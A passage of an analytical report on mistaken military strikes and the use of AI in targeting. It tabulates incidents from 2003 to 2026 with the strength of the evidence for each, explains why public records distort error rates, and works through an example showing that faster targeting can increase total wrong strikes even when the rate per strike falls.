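| RAF Tornado, 2003 (no AI) | Patriot's classification of aircraft and missiles | Software labelled the jet a missile; identification failed | Trusted the label and fired | Strong: published inquiry |
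| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 (no AI) | Patriot's classification | Software apparently labelled the jet a ballistic missile | Little is public | Weak: summary of a classified report |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 (no AI) | Communications and stored target data | The no-strike data never reached the crew | Relied on a vague description and fired | Strong: detailed inquiry |
| El Buur, Somalia, 2018 (AI unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Struck a vehicle carrying a woman and child | Moderate on the deaths; none on AI |
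| Barisha, 2019 (AI reported) | Vehicle detection | No software fault known | Judged a van hostile within about a minute | Moderate on the strike; weak on AI |
| Kabul, 2021 (no AI) | Nothing relevant reported | Communications between teams | Misread a driver's errands as an attack | Moderate: published summary of findings |
| Al-Rawi, Iraq, 2024 (AI unknown) | Possibly target detection | Unknown | Hit a car with a civilian nearby | Strong on the death; contradictory on AI |
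| USS Gettysburg, 2024 (no AI) | Tracking and identification | Identification failed without the crew knowing | Mistook a jet for a missile and fired | Good: Navy inquiry with parts removed |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 (AI unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Fired missiles that exploded near the airliner | Weak: a president's statement |
| Minab school, 2026 (AI unknown) | Unknown | Out-of-date maps | Approved the strike | Weak on the cause: leaks from an unpublished inquiry |
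| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 (AI unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Kuwaiti forces fired on allied jets | Weak: official and unnamed sources differ |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 (AI unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Another US aircraft targeted it by mistake | Weak: an early statement |

The El Buur strike was on 1 April 2018, a few months after Maven reached Somalia. Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023) identifies the dead as Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. They had caught a ride with some men after Luul could not reach her brother by phone.

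All the accidents with detailed public inquiries belong to the "no AI" group. They show how people misuse displays and trust wrong labels, but they can't show how often an image recognition model or a language model leads to a mistaken strike.

### What the record leaves out

Unlike an accident, which leaves bodies and wreckage, a prevented accident may leave nothing that outsiders can see. If software spots a child and a commander calls off the strike, people outside the headquarters probably won't hear of it, which makes the software look worse than it is. They probably also won't hear about it when an analyst rejects a wrong target that the software proposed, which makes the software look better than it is. A force could correct both distortions by logging every cancelled strike and every rejected target, with the reason.

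Officials and companies advertise successes, but usually without cases that others can check. Kraus describes a Maven team member's claim that the ten civilians killed in Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. That is possible, but the claim isn't based on a trial that compared results with and without the software.

Militaries also keep poor records of the errors people make without AI, so there is no reliable baseline. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that Africa Command tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 that alleged at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded in Somalia. The command publicly acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. If officials investigate AI-assisted strikes more thoroughly than older ones, AI will appear to have raised the error rate even if it hasn't.

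Official figures can also change long after the event. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report that first became public through a leak in August 2026 and covers attacks in Yemen in 2025. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) found that the military still hadn't accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

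Research on older strikes can supply part of the baseline. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analyses thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how the harm came about. In some cases, a force hit a valid target without noticing civilians nearby. Calculating an error rate from such incidents also requires the number of strikes that harmed no civilians.

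Even a reliable error rate doesn't determine how many people die, because faster targeting usually means more strikes. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 percent hit the wrong target. New software halves the error rate to 5 percent, and the force triples its strikes to 300:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong targets hit | 10 | 15 |

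The software has halved the error rate per strike, but the force now makes 50 percent more errors in total because it carries out more strikes. Total errors would have fallen only if the number of strikes had less than doubled. The force might argue that the additional strikes shorten the war or destroy launchers that would have killed more people, but it would need separate evidence for that.

The average can also hide how risky the additional strikes are. A force usually attacks its best-supported targets first, so faster targeting may lead it to attack less well-supported ones. In the example, the first 100 strikes might have an error rate of 4 percent and the other 200 a rate of 5.5 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but 11 of the 15 errors come from strikes that the force wouldn't have carried out at the old pace.
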